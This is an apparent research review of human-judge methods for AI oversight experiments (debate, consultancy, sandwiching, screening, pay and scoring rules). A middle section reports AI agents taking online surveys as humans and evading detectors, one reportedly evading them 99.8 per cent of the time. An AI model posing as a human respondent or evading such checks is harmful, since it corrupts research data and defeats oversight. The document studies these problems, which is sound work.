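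The 1 per cent figure is an average over all kinds of study, and the rate may be higher for judging debates. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and oversight studies tend to be both. The researchers also had no records from other chatbots, which about three quarters of these workers used more than once a month. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, who probably rely on it more than other Prolific members do.

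In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, admitting only people in the United States with an approval rating above 98 per cent. They treated copying the survey's text and pasting in text from elsewhere as the main sign of chatbot use, and flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on MTurk. About 41 per cent of the MTurk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together or were the same person. Each sample had only about 50 people, but the gap between the flagged rates is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. The survey required MTurk workers to have only 100 approved tasks, against 5,000 in the 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Even so, a team that repeated that experiment on MTurk today could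 not assume that its judges were people reading the arguments.

Approval ratings don't screen out chatbot users, because researchers rarely reject their work. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had approved 99.6 per cent of AI-assisted submissions, about the same as the rest. They had approved all 60 of the assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI. The perfect approval record that Liu and colleagues required is therefore weak evidence that their judges worked without AI.

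Prolific has offered a check for chatbot-written answers since May 2025, but it is optional and covers only open-ended questions. About half of the chatbot-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included fixed-response answers, such as a choice or a rating. Judges in debate studies typically give a choice and a rating, so the check would not detect chatbot use in their answers.

Other common safeguards are less effective than they seem. The participants Xu and Malkin flagged took longer over the survey than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), so removing people who finish quickly would not catch them. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used a chatbot, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers. Politely asking participants not to use AI may work better on Prolific. None of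 the 50 people Xu and Malkin asked there showed signs of using it, compared with four of the 50 they did not ask, but the samples are too small to show that the request made the difference.

The distortion caused by a few participants using chatbots varies between studies. Sehgal and colleagues describe one simulation in which a 10 per cent rate of chatbot assistance shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which a 4.4 per cent rate inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. In a study comparing debate with consultancy, participants' use of a chatbot that judges both equally well would hide a real difference between the two methods.

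### Respondents that are not people

An AI agent can also take an entire survey on its own. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one in 2025 that evaded detection 99.8 per cent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Researchers have since disagreed about how often AI agents take surveys in practice.

Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that his company's researchers recruited 5,200 participants on ten platforms and found that AI agents made up at most 1 per cent of participants on every platform except MTurk. Prolific has a commercial interest in that result. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed their tests for AI agents, depending on the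 platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took the same tests in person.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because a failed test does not prove that an agent took the survey. A person who is barely paying attention might fail too. For example, a 2022 paper attributed almost all the poor answers in one sample to bots, but later papers, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced most of them to people. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, though it hardly affects whether a judging study should drop a verdict.

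Low rates of agent use may not last, because agents have become cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each complete the same survey 40 times. The three that ran on the team's own computer cost nothing per survey beyond electricity, and one that used a commercial model cost four cents, while the study by Liu and colleagues paid $4.50. Every agent failed at least one of the team's checks, but no single check caught them all. Some were detected because they pasted text, and others because they followed instructions hidden from human readers. Written answers separated agents from people most clearly. The team ran the agents in early 2026 and did not train them to evade detection, so a determined cheat could now do better.

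Prolific, which already checked for chatbot text, now also checks for agents. Andrew Gordon of Prolific told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that the new check identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Independent researchers would need to repeat that test with newer agents. Researchers can also use a video question to screen out agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17 per cent of agents.

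The easiest precaution against chatbot use in oversight experiments is to require judges to write. Rahman and colleagues required at least 50 characters of feedback in every round and a written reason for the final verdict, which gives detectors text to analyze. Liu and colleagues made the explanation optional. Since a small group of workers accounts for most chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that panels track warning signs for each worker across many studies, which no single research team can do.

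### Consent and ethics review

Universities do not treat all of these studies alike. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues went through ethics review. A board might take an interest in their study because some participants were misled about COVID-19. In about half of the 140 consultancy sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up with a false belief. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that some arguments will mislead them, and give them the correct answers at the end. If researchers use participants' profiles to create model judges that imitate them, as Rahman and colleagues did, consent should cover that too.

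*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) notes that automated detectors of chatbot use give only probabilities, so researchers who rely on them to refuse payment will sometimes leave an honest participant unpaid. Researchers need much less certainty to exclude a suspect response from the analysis than to refuse to pay for it. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record their typing and clicks, and paid everyone, including those they suspected of using a chatbot.

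### An experiment on screening itself

No study described so far shows whether screening changes which oversight method works better, because each team compared methods only among the people it had admitted. To find out, researchers would give everyone the screening test and admit all human respondents regardless of score. They would then randomly assign each person to debate or consultancy and ask for one verdict on a topic the test had not covered. The analysis could model the log-odds of a correct verdict as α + βD + γS + δDS, where D is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, and S is the person's screening score minus the average.

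In this model, debate's advantage for a person with score S is β + δS. If δ is close to zero, researchers can choose any pass mark without changing the advantage much. If δ is not zero, the advantage changes sign at S = −β/δ. When that point falls within the range of scores people get, whether debate does better depends on the pass mark researchers set.

The experiment would need about 3,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that debate's lead is ten points bigger among those who pass the test than among those who fail. This assumes that half the participants would pass and that judges are right about 60 per cent of the time, with about 750 people in each of the four groups. Detecting a ten-point lead for debate overall would take only a quarter as many. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, 3,000 judges would cost $13,500 before bonuses and fees.

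The researchers could also use the same data to see what teams with different filters would have reported. They could rerun the comparison with only the participants who scored above 90 per cent on the test, then with only the top half, then with everyone, and check whether debate still comes out ahead.

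## Laypeople, domain experts and what each already knows

Screening can show that a judge reads carefully, but not that the judge suits the experiment. Judges who already know the answers will score well whatever help they get, while those who know nothing about the subject may accept whatever the AI system tells them and so score exactly as well as it does. Before crediting an oversight method with a result, researchers have to separate its effect from what the judges already knew.

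### People working with an unreliable chatbot

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment based on sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They may not ask a clinician or read the medical literature, and clinicians check the results only at the end. The Anthropic team simplified this plan by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by scoring their answers against existing answer keys instead of asking experts.

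The team hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, which paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for right answers. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that runs from high-school to professional level and includes many specialised subjects. The other five had five minutes per question to answer questions about long stories like those Parrish and colleagues used. Reading a whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so they had to search the text or ask the model.

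Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, often made mistakes. Participants chose what to ask it, and could reset its memory of the conversation to ask a question again and see whether the answer changed. They then picked one of four answers and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 25 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent. After each question they saw the right answer, which helped them learn which tactics worked. An overseer facing questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback.

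The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

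The team calculated the pooled figures by combining participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. The expert figures are only rough benchmarks. The 90 per cent is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score on the exam questions, and the 93.5 per cent comes from people who answered the story questions without a time limit.

People working with the model did about ten points better than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points better than people alone. Their average confidence on the exam questions also rose, from 54 to 80 per cent. The pooled answer reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. The team saw participants accept plausible false claims that they knew too little to doubt and could do little to check.

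These results cover only eight of the ten participants. In each group, one person working without the model scored far higher than the others, with 84 per cent against 57 on the exam questions and 89 against 49 on the stories. Both beat the model. The team left them out because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. Including the strong exam candidate would have raised the unaided average from 57 to about 63 per cent, still well below 75. But Bowman and colleagues concede that removing such people makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Since two of the ten participants were too able for the experiment, a study that recruits "laypeople" without testing what they know will probably include some who aren't.

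### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants said they asked the model for separate facts before asking it the whole question, and tested each answer option as a true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. If these tactics produced the gain, people can oversee a model by cross-examining it.

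Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a pattern that fits this explanation poorly. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. Each additional message was associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of a right answer. Participants who reset the conversation at least once, as cross-examination requires, were also less likely to be right. Bowman's team had repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and the gap in messages was wider, with 3.6 for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues add in the version published in 2026 that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

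They suggest a simple rule that could produce this pattern: people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose people alone knew a share k of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They were right 57.2 per cent of the time, so k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, which gives k = 0.43. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57.2 per cent of those questions, as it was overall, their combined accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6 per cent. Bowman's participants scored 75.4 per cent, which they could have reached without judging whether the model's reasoning was sound.

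The match is partly luck. People and models tend to find the same questions easy. If the model had been right on 70 per cent of the questions people knew, it would have been right on fewer of the others, and the rule would have given a score of only 70 per cent. If participants' prompting had raised the model to its best score of 65.6 per cent, the rule would have given 80 per cent. The observed score lies between these figures, so the rule could account for the whole gain, but we can't tell whether people followed it. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule may explain some of the gain.

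Question difficulty could also explain the message counts. People ask more about hard questions and get them wrong more often, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if every message helped. The statistical tests also treat some 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions, so the weaker results (p-values between .01 and .05) are less certain than they look. A better test would assign message limits at random and compare accuracy on the same questions.

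On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between messages and accuracy in either version of the experiment. The rule would have been of little use there because nobody had time to read the story and learn the answer. Instead, participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and searched the story for it. This is closer to real oversight because the participant checks the claim against evidence, but it works only when there is a text to check.

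If people did follow the rule on the exam questions, the gain will shrink as models improve. Under the rule, a person and a model together beat the model alone by k(1 − a), where k is the share of questions the person knows and a is the model's accuracy on those questions. With k at 0.43, the advantage is 18 percentage points when a is 0.57 and two points when a is 0.95. On questions they don't know, people following the rule accept the model's answer, so they never catch its mistakes. When Recchia and colleagues gave 192 Prolific participants questions chosen to be too hard for them, people who talked to a chatbot were right 71 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the chatbot alone.

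### Programmers reviewing code

People with relevant training can check some answers themselves, but they may still miss a great deal. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each example. The study compared their reviews with those of CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model trained to point out faults in code.

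To know where the bugs were, the team paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Raters then scored each review on whether it caught the bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The bugs were selected because a critic sometimes missed them, which should have worked against the models, so the selection is unlikely to explain their lead. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example) and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Someone with five years of Python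 experience can therefore still be a layperson about the particular code they are reviewing.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They deleted the model's comments more often than they added new ones, so they contributed mostly by removing false alarms. This is probably easier than finding a bug unprompted, because a programmer can test a specific complaint by running the code.

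The team also tried the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a substantially lower rating to only 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive rather than correct. The models date from 2024, and contractors with the same experience would probably fall further behind today's models.

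### Law students reviewing court cases

The 66 law students in Worledge and colleagues' trial of the court assistant fell between laypeople and experts, since they knew legal terms but had never reviewed debt-collection cases. A research attorney from the court helped design an 80-minute training session, with practice cases and printed reference sheets. The team then randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes for each, and decided whether the case met seven legal requirements. They received a $100 gift card and dinner for the four-hour session.

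The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group, or 408 in total. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the trial, since 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews.

Students with the assistant made the right decision on about 94 per cent of requirements, compared with about 88 per cent for students without it, and spent 26 per cent less time on each. They gained most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. They made 62 per cent fewer errors than unaided students on the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt.

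The assistant alone was right on about 93 per cent of requirements. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored within about a point of students who could overrule the assistant, and the team did not show that this difference was statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they must also have overruled some correct recommendations, which would explain why they gained so little overall. On most requirements, there were a few cases where students accepted a wrong recommendation and unaided students had decided correctly. This was the harm from automation bias that the team most wanted to avoid.

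Worledge and colleagues caution that court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of cases, which may change how well they use the assistant. They plan a year-long study at the court.

### Comparing experts and laypeople directly

Experiments in which experts and laypeople judge the same AI answers under the same conditions are hard to find. OpenAI's study of programmers included no novices, and the study of law students included no court attorneys. The court's records allow only a crude comparison between the students and the attorneys. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have stopped the judgment. Unaided students rejected about eight of the 11 cases they reviewed that had such defects. But the students had a checklist and more time than the court's attorneys, so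 we can't attribute the difference to who did the reviewing.

The closest to a direct test is a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which freelancers checked AI answers on contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict how much probability people gave to the right answer. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. Of 116 participants, including ten who worked without AI, 16 reported medical experience and ten reported legal experience, and the team counted students of these subjects as experienced. The team also tested whether people with medical experience did better across all the questions, including those on Lojban, rather than on the surgery questions alone, so the analysis could have missed a real advantage in one subject.

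Research on other kinds of human-AI teams suggests that whether adding a person helps depends heavily on how their ability compares with the AI system's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whose review Recchia and colleagues summarise, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When people alone did better than the AI system, the combination usually did better than either alone. Adding a person to a system that did better than people usually made the results worse than the system's own. Most oversight research is about this second case.

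### The trouble with either kind of judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues for using experts because people without specialist knowledge can't reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate or whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. If judges can't tell good arguments from bad ones in the subject, an experiment may record only which answer sounded better.

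However, the more the expert knows, the less the experiment resembles the situation researchers care about. A surgeon who can see at once which answer is right doesn't need a debate, and we can't infer from her high score how well she would oversee a system that knew more surgery than she did. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models' output reliably. Laypeople are already outmatched and may have no better option than to defer to the system.

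Overall accuracy can hide deference. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 per cent of questions with two possible answers. A judge who always accepts its answer scores 80 per cent, without providing any oversight. A judge who accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones scores only slightly higher, at 82 per cent. Researchers can tell these judges apart by reporting separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, since the two rates are equal for someone who defers blindly.

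In consultancy, judges gain nothing by deferring, because the adviser is wrong half the time. But Recchia and colleagues point out that this leaves out the situation that worries them, in which judges lower their guard because they know the system is usually right. Studying that situation requires a system that is usually right and enough questions to include a useful number of its mistakes.

Asking judges for their answer before giving them any help, as Carro and colleagues did, lets researchers separate what the judges already knew from what the method added. It also reveals false beliefs. The sceptics in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* held firm views on COVID-19, many of them wrong. A judge like that who answers the questions they think they know and defers on the rest will be confidently wrong on the questions where they most need help.

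### An experiment with two kinds of expert

Sandwiching assumes that a layperson facing an ordinary question in a field behaves much like an expert facing a question beyond the expert's ability. To test this, researchers could give surgeons and contract lawyers questions on both surgery and contract law. Each person would be an expert on half the questions and a layperson on the rest, so differences in motivation or general ability would matter much less. Some questions would have to be so hard that unaided specialists do no better than chance. Researchers would need a slower way to establish the right answers to these, such as a panel with several days to investigate each one.

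Participants would first give their own answer and their confidence in it. Researchers would then randomly show them either the AI system's answer alone or a debate about it, and participants would judge again. The crucial comparison is between laypeople on ordinary questions and specialists on very hard ones, because both groups start out guessing. Researchers would measure how much the debate helps each group reject the system's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones.

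If debate helps laypeople and experts equally, laypeople can stand in for outmatched experts in studies, at least in these fields. Experts might gain more, because they can recognise a weak argument even when they don't know the answer. They might instead gain less if they stick to a mistaken first answer, and studies of laypeople would then make oversight look safer than it is.

Such a study would be large because it relies on judgments of the system's wrong answers. If one group rejects 50 per cent of wrong answers and another 35 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 170 judgments of wrong answers from each group. If the system is wrong on a quarter of the questions, each group must make about 680 judgments, and the specialists would expect professional rates. Testing whether debate raises the rejection rate by 15 points more in one group than in the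 other takes about four times as many judgments in total. A cheaper first step would be to reanalyse the data from the freelancers and check whether those with medical experience did better on the surgery questions, though there are so few of them that the analysis could detect only a large advantage.

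## Pay and rewards for accuracy

Specialists expect professional rates, but researchers also have to decide whether to pay for hours worked, tasks finished, right answers or honest statements of confidence. Each gives judges a different incentive to hurry, think hard or exaggerate. Few oversight studies have tested whether these incentives change judgments, and those that have could have detected only large effects.

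### What researchers pay for

An hourly wage gives judges no reason to rush, but it doesn't directly reward accuracy. Bowman and colleagues paid this way, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, paid a flat $35 an hour to people who judged debates between language models. Hourly pay suits small groups whose work researchers can inspect. Khan and colleagues read the explanations judges wrote during a trial period and dropped judges whose explanations were poor.

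A fixed fee per task rewards speed, since a judge who finishes in half the time doubles their hourly earnings. Researchers who pay this way usually add a check on effort. Liu and colleagues used countdowns. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $17.50 a question and asked them to record their screens while researching each answer.

Researchers can also pay a bonus for each right answer, as Liu and colleagues did with 50 cents. A judge who guesses between two answers would earn an average of 25 cents per question from that bonus, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time would earn 35. At the study's rate of $18 an hour, the extra ten cents equals the pay for 20 seconds of work. Judges who read carefully probably did so for other reasons, such as interest or fear of losing the fee.

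A threshold bonus is a lump sum paid to anyone whose results pass a set mark. Parrish and colleagues used one in the reading test they gave MTurk workers. Such a bonus motivates people near the mark but does little to motivate those who are sure to pass or sure to fail.

None of these schemes rewards judges for stating their confidence honestly, which takes a proper scoring rule.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

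Paying judges in proportion to the probability they gave to the right answer encourages them to overstate their confidence. Suppose a judge believes with probability q that the chosen answer is right, and reports confidence p. The expected payment is proportional to qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which rises with p whenever q is above one half. A judge who is 51 per cent sure therefore earns the most on average by reporting 100 per cent confidence.

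The quadratic scoring rule corrects this by making large errors disproportionately expensive. The judge scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. The expected score is

q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on what the judge reports. It is zero when p equals q and lowers the score otherwise, so the judge does best by reporting the true belief. Overstating that belief by ten points lowers the score exactly as much as understating it by ten.

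The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the answer is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the maximum is again at p = q. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this rule punishes extreme overconfidence much more harshly. Someone who gives the true answer a probability of zero scores minus infinity, and experimenters cannot charge an infinite penalty. Researchers can avoid the problem by capping the confidence that judges may state.

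The table shows what a judge who is 70 per cent sure can expect from different reports. The first three columns are in cents, with a maximum bonus of 50 cents. The last column is in points and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Stated confidence | Fixed bonus if right | Bonus proportional to probability on the right answer | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | −1.00 |
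| 70% | 35.0 | 29.0 | 39.5 | −0.88 |
| 95% | 35.0 | 34.0 | 36.4 | −1.35 |
| 100% | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, a judge who is 70 per cent confident has an expected score of 0.79 for reporting that honestly and 0.7275 for reporting 95 per cent. With a 50-cent bonus, exaggerating lowers the judge's expected pay by about three cents. Honest reporting earns the most on average, but the difference is small enough that a judge who likes to sound certain may exaggerate anyway.

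The quadratic rule also gives judges less reason to work. A judge who reads nothing and reports 50 per cent confidence always gets 37.5 cents. Reading carefully enough to become 70 per cent sure raises the expected payment by two cents, compared with ten cents under the fixed bonus.

Researchers can strengthen the incentives by rescaling the score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper when it is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added. Multiplying the quadratic score by four and subtracting three gives a rule that pays nothing for a report of 50 per cent and the full bonus for a correct report of 100 per cent. Exaggerating from 70 to 95 per cent then costs 12.5 cents instead of three, but a judge who is certain and wrong owes $1.50. If the researchers waive such debts, every wrong answer pays nothing, whatever the stated confidence,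 and claiming certainty becomes the best strategy again. To avoid this, they would have to give judges money at the start and deduct losses from it.

The proofs also assume that judges care only about their average earnings. A judge who dislikes risk will move their reports towards 50 per cent, where the payment is certain. In theory, researchers can remove this distortion by letting the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, but judges then have to understand the lottery as well as the scoring formula.

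### Scoring rules in use

Khan and colleagues tried the quadratic rule, but judges misread it. During a week of training, the team showed judges an overall score that had no effect on their pay. Judges found the score confusing, and many thought the best way to raise it was to claim maximum confidence on every question. The team then removed the score, told judges to match their confidence to their accuracy, and had them practise with a calibration game.

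The judges' theory may have been nearly correct for their practice questions, which came from an easy set. A judge who is right nine times out of ten should report 90 per cent, but reporting 95 per cent, the highest figure the interface allowed, lowers the expected score by only 0.0025 points a question. The loss would have been much larger on the harder questions of the main experiment, but judges never saw the right answers to those. They also saw the score only after the answer, when it was plain that higher confidence would have earned more on every question they had got right.

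*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the logarithmic rule with a penalty for continuing. Judges questioned debaters or a consultant about a story that the judges could not read, and decided when to stop. Their score was log₂ p* − 0.05t, where p* is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The penalty doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the rule remains proper. The screen showed judges the score they would receive if they stopped there and each answer turned out to be correct. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, and the team ranked them on a leaderboard by average score.

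The team set the charge for another round at 0.05 because a judge who is 90 per cent sure would gain more than that if the round raised their confidence by two percentage points. For a well-calibrated judge, that rise does improve the expected score by 0.067, from −0.469 to −0.402. However, a well-calibrated judge can't expect their confidence to rise on average, because a judge who expected to be 92 per cent sure after the next round should already be 92 per cent sure. Another round helps because it may move their confidence a long way in either direction. The expected gain covers the charge only if the round is likely to move the judge's confidence up or down by seven or eight points when they start at 90 per cent, or by about 13 points when they start at 50 per cent.

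Judges still stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest that reading another round took effort that their reward formula left out. They propose increasing the reward for being right or requiring at least one more round.

The scores also show overconfidence that accuracy alone would not. Judges were right in 74 per cent of the consultancies with a human adviser, yet they averaged −1.24 points, worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50 per cent at the start and stopping. Deductions for about four rounds account for roughly 0.2 of that loss. Before deductions, a judge who reported 74 per cent every time would have averaged −0.83, about 0.2 better than the actual judges, whose confidence did not match their accuracy. Michael and colleagues found them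 consistently overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90 per cent sure.

Judges stated a probability after every round, and the debaters could see it, but only the last one affected the judges' reward. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misreport the earlier ones, but a judge could pretend to be unsure to draw out more evidence without losing any reward. In feedback sessions, participants recommended the similar tactic of confronting a consultant with the case for the opposite answer, to make them search harder for evidence against it.

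A payment for abstaining is easier to explain than either rule. If a right answer pays $1, a wrong answer nothing and an abstention 70 cents, a judge does best by answering only when more than 70 per cent sure. The judge's choice shows only whether their confidence is above or below 70 per cent, but that may be enough for an overseer deciding whether to ask for help. In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments gave fewer wrong verdicts when abstaining paid more. The two rounds may have differed in other ways, but the fall suggests that judges respond to a rule they understand.

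### The bonus that nobody earned

Recchia and colleagues ran the most direct test of bonuses in an oversight experiment. In their study, 192 Prolific participants questioned a chatbot, GPT-3.5, about problems too hard for them. The team randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Half of the participants saw two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation. Half of those who saw the arguments, and half of those who didn't, knew that they could earn a £6 bonus.

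Each participant answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The team had asked the model each question directly beforehand, and chose the questions so that each participant got three the model had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. They gave a first answer and a probability, read the arguments if their group had them, talked to the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. The fee was £18.16, and the median times for the parts of the session add up to about 65 minutes.

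The bonus depended on GPT-3.5's accuracy rather than the participants' own. After the experiment, the team showed the model one of each participant's conversations, told it to imitate that person's way of asking questions, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75 per cent. A participant earned £6 if the imitation raised the model's accuracy by at least ten points, to 85 per cent. Nobody earned the bonus, and the highest score, 84.9 per cent, came from imitating someone whose long exchanges had made the model reconsider its answers.

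Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, calibration, the probability people gave to the right answer or how far they moved towards the model's answer. This is weak evidence about whether money makes judges more accurate, because the bonus was for something other than accuracy and participants could not tell whether they were close to earning it. The experiment was also small. With 96 people and 384 judgments in each half, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if the difference was at least about nine percentage points.

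The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy, which rose from 55 per cent to 69 per cent without them and 73 per cent with them. Participants who saw no arguments did significantly worse than the model, which scored 75 per cent. Seeing both sides made people more cautious about the model's answer. The odds they gave it rose about threefold during the session, compared with fivefold for people who saw no arguments.

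That caution helped on the questions where the model was wrong. Each participant faced one such question, and 72 of the 192 got it right. Participants who had read both arguments did significantly better on these questions, although the team had not planned that comparison in advance. In 40 of the 72 cases, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Participants who saw no arguments nevertheless had better Brier scores, because they deferred confidently to a model that was usually right. Payment based on the Brier score, which rewards the same reports as the quadratic rule, would therefore have given these participants more money even though they checked less.

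### Bonuses when the AI system is usually right

The later experiment by Recchia and colleagues paid 39 of its 106 freelancers for accuracy. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each answer. The first 67 to finish earned $17.50 a question, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. The other 39 received the same fee, plus $20 for learning the instructions and $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Someone who answered three-quarters of those correctly would earn about $500 on top of a basic fee of $840.

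This large bonus did not clearly improve accuracy. Half the freelancers in each wave received research questions written by the AI system. Accuracy was 74 per cent in both waves for those without the questions, and rose from 72 to 75 per cent for those with them. The team changed several instructions between waves and did not assign people to waves at random, so this three-point rise may have another cause. Participants in the second wave could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Second-wave participants still became more confident in the system's wrong answers after researching them.

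One reason may be that the bonus rewarded agreement with the AI system. The system was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have earned about $506. The best of the ten freelancers who worked without the system got 89.6 per cent right, which would have earned about $605 under the same bonus, or $99 more for some 16 hours of research. The bonus therefore gave people little reason to do the research well, although the screen recordings made it hard to skip.

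Researchers could remove the reward for deference by paying more for correct verdicts on questions the AI system gets wrong. If the system is right on three questions out of four, paying three times as much for the one it gets wrong means that accepting every answer earns the same as rejecting every answer. A judge can then earn more only by telling right answers from wrong ones. This weighting may also suit real oversight, where missing an AI system's rare mistakes could do serious harm.

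However, this weighting would distort confidence reports. Under a quadratic rule with those weights, a judge who is 75 per cent sure that the AI system is right earns most by reporting 50 per cent. Researchers would have to apply the weighted bonus only to the choice of answer, or correct the confidence reports afterwards. Judges who learned of the weights would also become more suspicious of the AI system, so the study could no longer measure how much people defer to it without a warning.

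### How pay changes who takes part

Pay also affects who agrees to take part. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. Between the first and second rounds, METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it believes this changed who took part. More developers also declined because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably makes the tools look less useful than they are, and calls the new data an unreliable signal.

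The second round covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. AI tools cut the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent among developers returning from the first round and 4 per cent among new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers reported holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Random assignment could not correct for this, because it covered only the tasks that developers submitted. The available figures do not separate the effect of the pay cut from the effect of developers' reluctance to work without AI.

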